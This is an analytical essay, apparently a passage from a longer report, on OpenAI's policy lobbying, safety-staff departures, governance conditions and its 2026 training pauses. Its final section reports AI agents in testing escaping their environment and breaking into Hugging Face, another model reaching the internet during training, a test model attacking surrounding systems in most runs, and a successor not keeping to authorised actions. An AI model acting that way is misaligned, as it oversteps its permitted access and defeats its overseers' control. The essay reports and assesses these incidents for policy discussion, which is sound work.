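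In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under its proposal, companies that joined a voluntary federal program on testing and security would be exempt from binding state rules on the security of frontier models. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, and OpenAI argued that obeying many different laws would slow American companies while China caught up.

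Altman returned to the Senate two months later. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, found that he barely mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. Altman wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". When Senator Ted Cruz suggested a European-style system of approval before release, Altman called it disastrous, though his own licensing plan would have worked similarly. He said America was ahead of China by "not a huge amount of time". The Charter had presented a strong position in AI as a way to make the technology safer, but Altman was now using the need to stay ahead as an argument against strict rules.

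The hearing was about competition with China, so Altman was partly answering the senators' questions. But he again had access to senators, who were just as deferential as before, and he didn't use it to bring the subject back to safety.

Congress did not give OpenAI and other companies the pre-emption they wanted. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December, Trump signed an executive order, which can't cancel state laws by itself but told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

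### The super PAC and the subpoenas

Frontier companies also give their leaders the money to influence elections, which the Charter doesn't discuss. Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave the group $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns shares in OpenAI, gave $50 million together with its two founders.

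By October 2026, the group was spending on at least 48 races for Congress. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that OpenAI says it supports.

OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI does not mean being against regulation, and the group says it wants a strong national framework. A person can support a single federal law and still oppose state ones. But candidates see that OpenAI's president helps pay for campaigns against people who write AI safety laws, and it probably doesn't reassure them much that he gave the money personally. The Brockmans later dropped a pledge of another $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Reuters cites. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a rival group that opposes federal pre-emption.

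In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits. Most had criticised its plan to become a more conventional company, which Elon Musk was suing to stop. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to the home of Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, a small group that had helped to write SB 53. OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill, including those with legislators.

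Kwon explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had sided with him. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode. A party to a lawsuit can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying for apparently independent criticism, but it's harder to see why OpenAI needed a non-profit's correspondence with legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on explaining its mission, said publicly that this did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

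The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but they took up the time of organisations with only a few staff. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover it afterwards. If other small groups become more careful about criticising OpenAI as a result, that harms safety, although the harm would be very hard to see.

### From state laws to mandatory national rules

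OpenAI now says it has supported California's SB 53, but its behaviour at the time was more ambiguous. In August 2025 it wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI welcomed the law after it was signed, as a step towards rules that would match federal ones.

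OpenAI also expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI's policy agenda listed both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as models for other states, and the company praised them for requiring public reports on catastrophic risk and protecting whistleblowers. OpenAI still supported federal pre-emption of state laws, but only once Congress had passed a comprehensive framework. This was a real concession, because in March 2025 the company had wanted relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

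On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national rules. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that faster AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, and wanted it to act before it adjourned. He also favoured shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

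Until Congress acts, Lehane wants states to adopt similar rules that Congress can later copy, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, a wire report, said that OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of them.

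Six days later, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate. Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits more than three years earlier.

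### New evidence or protection for incumbents

On one reading, OpenAI changed its mind because the facts changed. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in September it released Astra, a much more capable model. Lehane also asked for a rule that if a company's model gets past another organisation's security and reaches protected systems, the company must promptly tell the victim in writing. That rule would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, and companies don't usually ask for a new legal duty so soon after doing what it covers.

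The timing supports this reading less than it first appears to. OpenAI had already backed state safety laws and compulsory federal testing in June, before the breach and Astra's release. Lehane endorsed the four California bills after the legislature had passed them, so his support could only influence whether Newsom signed them. OpenAI was similarly late in backing SB 53 and RAISE, and endorsing a bill after the difficult votes requires little from a company and has little effect.

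Others think OpenAI is protecting its own position. NDTV cites critics close to the White House who say large AI companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors. If an audit and its paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that takes in $20 billion.

OpenAI has consistently asked for rules that exempt small companies. In 2023, Altman said that oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, GeekWire reported. In 2026, Lehane said that the rules should exempt start-ups, and he warned Congress not to use safety law to restrict open models, which are among OpenAI's cheapest competitors. A company trying to shut out competition would probably have asked for rules that burdened start-ups and open models. The rules OpenAI asked for might still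 hurt a well-funded newcomer just as it reached the frontier, but that newcomer would then pose the same risks as OpenAI.

The charge of self-interest is more convincing on pre-emption. Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI praises state laws while a super PAC that its president helped fund campaigns for Congress to override them. A moderate federal law that blocked stricter state ones could leave OpenAI with fewer obligations than it would otherwise have, even if the company fully supported that law.

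Public opinion may be a better explanation than either reading. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders give "lip service" to regulation because they know what the public wants. By September 2026, both parties were discussing strict rules, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to help write it. If OpenAI was responding to that pressure, Lehane's statement reflects the political pressure on OpenAI at least as much as OpenAI's influence on politics.

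### What Congress has done since

Congress had passed none of the main frontier safety bills by early December 2026. On 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who had questioned Altman in 2023, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House produced only a voluntary accord, which Brockman signed for OpenAI.

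Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys the bills, which differ greatly in how much power they would give the government.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by the end of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend work that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; one of its two authors is rewriting it |
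| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses in September |

The power to suspend work is the part of the FRONTIER Act closest to Altman's 2023 proposal. But under his proposal a developer would need permission before starting, while the bill would let the developer proceed until an official could show imminent danger. An official who learns about a model late may not be able to show that in time.

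OpenAI's accident influenced the AI Kill Switch Act more than the company's advice did. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might not have covered that breach, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

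Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improved the prospects for safety bills and made pre-emption less likely. Trump can still veto bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts investigations before laws. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

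The main dispute is still over how far federal law should limit state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote it, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The head of a technology trade group replied that companies need consistent rules across the country (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

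Trahan's version would include most of the safety rules Lehane asked for and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would not give OpenAI the relief from stricter state laws it has sought since 2025. If OpenAI lobbied for that version anyway, its September statement would be much harder to dismiss as self-interest.

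## Safety staff departures and lost credibility

OpenAI's credibility with lawmakers and rivals depends partly on how it kept earlier promises, and people who worked there are best placed to judge that. Many of its safety researchers have left since 2020, and several said publicly that the company was neglecting safety. Their departures also matter to the Charter's claim, because being at the frontier is supposed to help OpenAI recruit people who study AI risk. Recruiting them does little good if they leave because they can't do the work.

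### The Anthropic founders and the 2023 board crisis

The first large group began to leave at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic the next year with several colleagues. He has denied leaving over OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He said he had his own vision of how to build AI safely and found it unproductive to argue with someone else's. This criticism of OpenAI's leaders was mild compared with later ones.

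OpenAI's next, much more public crisis came in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting that Altman had allegedly led one board member to believe, falsely, that a second wanted to remove a third. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman returned within a week. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He and two other members who had voted for it lost their board seats.

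A law firm then reviewed the affair. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not because it was worried about product safety. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

The crisis is therefore weak evidence that the board thought OpenAI's models were dangerous. It did more damage to OpenAI's claim that a non-profit board could overrule the business in the public interest, because when the board tried to, pressure from staff and investors reversed its decision within days.

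### The end of the Superalignment team

By mid-May 2024, Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. They included Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its other members, about 25 people, to different research groups.

Only two of the eight had publicly blamed OpenAI's approach to safety, according to Transformer. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI had reportedly fired two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information. Transformer quotes no complaints from the other four. Sutskever had still not publicly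 criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025, according to Nolan (2025).

Kokotajlo later gave the best-known count, telling Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left by August 2024. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 over roughly the same period. If these figures are right, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to 1%.

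The count comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, who had left in April, and it excludes people who work on the safety of current products. Some of the Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. Kokotajlo did not claim to know why everyone had left, though he thought people were "individually giving up". John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic that August, said that he left to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research.

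Even so, the departures hurt the research that depended most on OpenAI's position. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" had twelve authors, and seven of them had left the company within nine months of publication.

Some prominent researchers would not consider this a great loss. Goldman cites Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, who think the danger AI poses to humanity is overhyped. OpenAI can't easily make that argument, because when it set up the team it said superintelligence could pose an existential risk and that nobody knew how to control it.

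### The promise of 20% of compute

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Because the promise covered only compute secured by that July, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more. Many people remember it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

Even the team didn't know exactly what the promise meant. According to a source in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, it might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

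Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more between budgets, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but another said the problem had existed from the start. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

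A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The loosest reading of OpenAI's promise might have allowed that in the first year, with most of the compute to come later, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. When senators asked about the pledge that summer, the company replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was keeping it. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and dedicated the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence. It also makes the pledge almost impossible to check. If safety work includes RLHF and routine product testing, OpenAI could reach 20% without giving any compute to research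 on superhuman AI.

The episode weakens the argument that safety researchers need to work at frontier labs to get enough compute. OpenAI had far more compute than any university, but its safety researchers had to compete for it with product teams. According to Kahn, the shortage kept the Superalignment team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

The silence of many former employees is weaker evidence than it seems, because criticizing OpenAI could have cost them a lot of money. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from disparaging it or even mentioning that the ban existed. Those who refused to sign would lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than anything else they owned. OpenAI could also take back the shares of anyone who signed and then broke the agreement.

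Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could speak freely, according to Transformer. That sacrifice shows he was sincere and makes his criticism more credible than an anonymous complaint, though he could still be wrong.

The news site Vox revealed the terms a few days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. By the end of the month, the company had dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. It later published its whistleblowing policy in full. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company it assessed had done so, though it noted that OpenAI had acted only after the press reports.

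OpenAI fixed the problem quickly once it became public, but some people who left before May 2024 may have kept quiet to protect their savings, even if OpenAI never carried out its threat. Others may have had no complaints, so it is impossible to say what share of these early departures were about safety.

### Departures since the end of Superalignment

In October 2024 Miles Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI moved the staff to other teams and that it had given employees just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and to work on policy from outside the industry. He had been one of the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return, so he was hardly a long-standing opponent, though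 Obsolete finds hints of frustration in his farewell post.

Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He was criticising the whole industry, as was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought companies were racing to build AI they might not be able to control. OpenAI's rivals lose people over safety too, and some of those who left OpenAI might have been just as unhappy elsewhere.

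OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam in September 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026. Achiam left the company in July, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group for two years, left the same month. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) points out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The change could help safety researchers get the early access to models and compute that they need. But it also makes the person responsible for safety responsible for research progress, which they may be less inclined to delay.

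Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property.

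OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described. It also said it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, a safety researcher still at the company might reasonably become more cautious about talking to evaluators, because nobody has publicly explained what the three did wrong.

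David Robinson resigned at almost the same time and blamed the company's culture. He had led the writing of system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

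Robinson was criticizing iterative deployment, which works best when each failure is small enough to learn from. GPT-2's failures were that small, but those of a model that can break into other companies' computers may not be. Robinson wants companies to learn from safety experts in other fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems. OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

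### The missing word and the new legal duties

OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission in its tax filing for 2024 became a popular example of its changing priorities, though the new wording is close to what its Charter had said since 2018. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduces the wording in each filing. In the filings for 2016 to 2021, the stated mission included building or deploying "safe AI technology". Those for 2022 and 2023 added that AI should be built so that it "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 gives the mission only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

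The new wording is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's goals have changed. OpenAI says the new words serve the same goal. But in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the deletion of "safely", argues that it is harder to hold a board accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. The filing, released the month after OpenAI completed its conversion into a more conventional business, also dropped the promise that OpenAI would not be constrained by a need to make money.

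As part of that conversion, in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI accept 20 conditions, which gave it some duties stronger than a mission statement. When deciding on safety and security, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The non-profit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

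The company also had to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group that had opposed the original plan, calls this an important concession but says it isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general asked for the Charter to be kept, but six months later, Altman's five principles of April 2026 left out that promise.

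The group also worried about who would enforce the conditions. All but one of the directors sat on both boards, so the non-profit's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The non-profit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed. But if the directors ignore safety for commercial reasons, the attorneys general can now go to court. OpenAI did not offer these protections in its original plan, and they exist because public officials were unwilling to rely on its promises.

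### What witnesses said in the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its non-profit purpose. The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), but some testimony concerned safety.

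Murati gave the most specific evidence. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. If she is right, the chief executive misled his chief technology officer about a safeguard that OpenAI presented as part of its release process. Her testimony is stronger evidence than most of the anonymous reports because she was under oath and described something that had happened to her.

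However, she now runs a competing AI company, and her testimony did not entirely favour Musk. She said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former board member who works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, testified that board members had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with them.

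OpenAI's side also had a story about safety. Achiam described interrupting Musk's farewell speech to the staff in 2018 to say that Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a trophy shaped like a donkey's hindquarters, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI's lawyers tried to show it to the jury, but the judge did not want it.

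The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk plans to appeal. The jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether Altman had misled Murati, so the verdict did not clear Altman's name, although OpenAI's lawyer said the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts". When Musk's lawyer asked Altman if he was honest, Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

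### Ratings and surveys

Outside ratings of OpenAI's safety practices have not fallen despite former employees' criticism. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practices, gave OpenAI a C in July 2025 and a C+ that December. In December, Anthropic also got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got Ds. OpenAI ranked near the top, but the grades were poor overall, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe.

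The experts graded mostly what companies disclose, and OpenAI discloses more about safety than Meta or xAI. Staff also see what happens when a safety researcher asks for compute or wants to delay a launch. A company can get good grades while its own researchers lose faith in it, so the grades don't refute people like Leike and Robinson. But the grades do suggest that anyone who wanted to work for a safer frontier developer had few options besides Anthropic.

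Surveys are less useful because they usually ask about AI companies as a group. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that more than half of both the American adults and the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. OpenAI is the best known of these companies and may have contributed to the distrust, but the survey can't show how much.

### Where the people went

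The departures may have helped AI safety outside OpenAI, because former employees have gone on to run or advise many of the organisations that now influence how developers handle risk.

| Former OpenAI employee | What they did next |
| --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | Founded Anthropic, which hired Leike and Schulman in 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Founded ARC, then led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute |
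| Beth Barnes | Led ARC's evaluation team, which became METR |
| Geoffrey Irving | Joined DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the British government's testing institute |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it will build nothing else |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and its risks |
| Miles Brundage | Founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies |

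The GPT-4 system card, which legislators later cited, included ARC's tests of the model, and METR investigated OpenAI's own agents in 2026. Anthropic backed SB 53 before OpenAI did. On this reading, OpenAI trained people and its influence spread as they left. That might count as success under the Charter, since OpenAI can fulfil its mission by helping others.

The argument is strongest for Anthropic's founders. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, and nobody could have learned to build such a model at a university. But the same experience let them create another frontier competitor, and OpenAI's Charter had warned against a race. Anthropic has made AI safer overall only if its influence on safety outweighs the risk from the extra competition, and that can't be determined from the departures.

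For others, OpenAI's contribution is less clear. Leike and Irving had careers in AI research outside OpenAI, and Christiano was writing about alignment before he joined. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had learned "a bunch of useful stuff" at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference, but also wished he had left earlier. People listened to him largely because he had inside knowledge of a leading company and was willing to give up money to talk about it, so OpenAI's fame helped him in a way the company didn't intend.

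Some former employees have also used their influence against OpenAI. In August 2024, when the company opposed SB 1047, Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith". It would be odd to credit OpenAI with their efforts to pass a law it opposed. If the benefit comes from people learning at the frontier and then leaving, it is a much stronger argument for having worked at OpenAI than for OpenAI staying in the lead.

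OpenAI can still attract people whom the field respects. In September 2026 Christiano, who had led its early work on RLHF, joined the non-profit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which has the legal power to stop a release. Few people outside the company understand its safety problems as well as he does. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it "rises to the occasion", but that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

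## The 2026 agent breaches, training pauses and outside scrutiny

By the time Christiano joined OpenAI's board, outsiders had plenty of the company's behaviour to judge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that does a task by acting on a computer, such as by writing and running programs. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced its agents were responsible.

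The months that followed are the best recent test of whether a leading developer can make others more cautious. OpenAI had one of the most capable models and first-hand evidence that such models could do harm, and it publicly slowed down. If its rivals had slowed down in response, that would be strong evidence for the Charter's claim.

### What OpenAI paused

Straight after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had also paused some training. It cited the breach and early evidence that Astra might cross the highest threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The later dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training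 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI paused | When | Restarted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running frontier models on research computers with access to code or the internet | Straight after the breach | Gradually, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Before 18 August | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Before 18 August | 28 August |
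| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September | 1 October |

The August measures were narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI wrote that they were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Smaller training runs continued, and Astra came out at the start of September.

Still, OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. But OpenAI would have had to repair its systems after such a breach whatever it thought about AI risk in general, so the pause is weaker evidence of its intentions than the cost alone suggests.

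The breach also revealed a gap in OpenAI's rules. The models involved were still in testing, and OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. In August it said it would extend the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. It now requires stronger evidence that a model is aligned throughout training.

OpenAI then built a test modelled on the breach to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the systems around it instead. Without its usual safeguards, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date".

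That was on 1 September. On 20 September another research model got onto the internet during a training run, and OpenAI paused again. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. The pause lasted 11 days, and Altman and Brockman later cited it as an example of what OpenAI gives up to be cautious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. A rival that wanted to match the pause might therefore not have known for three weeks that it was over.

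On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This was probably OpenAI's most impressive act of restraint in the period, because it gave up a product it could have sold, whereas the training pauses gave it time to repair systems it needed anyway. The decision suggests that Astra's good test results did not carry over to its successor.

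### Whether rivals slowed down

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the August delay possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. On 19 August the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the whole frontier was "sort of paused". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but pointed out that no formal agreement required AI companies to do the same.

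Anthropic came closest to following OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. On 31 August it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its own breaches would have been reason enough for these steps. However, it disclosed them only nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI's accident may have prompted it to look for breaches. If so, OpenAI influenced Anthropic by having an accident and admitting it, and OpenAI's pause may have had no additional effect.

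Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. But he used the delay to argue against a general slowdown, implying that one was unnecessary if companies could make such decisions themselves.

Neither company gave OpenAI's pause as its reason, but in 2019 Hugging Face and AI21 openly named OpenAI as their reason for holding back. They lost little by holding back, while a company that stops training its best model in 2026 may lose customers to a competitor that keeps training.

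A company might also have followed OpenAI without saying so. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, claiming that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development, as WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported. The lawsuit gives companies a strong reason not to announce that they are slowing down to match a rival, so the lack of such announcements is weaker evidence that none did.

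The companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, and a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, on 7 October. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT the same day. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that the first week of October "did not look like a pause". But companies finish most of a model's training well before they release it, so the launches are weak evidence of how fast anyone was training then.

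### Anthropic proposes a slower pace

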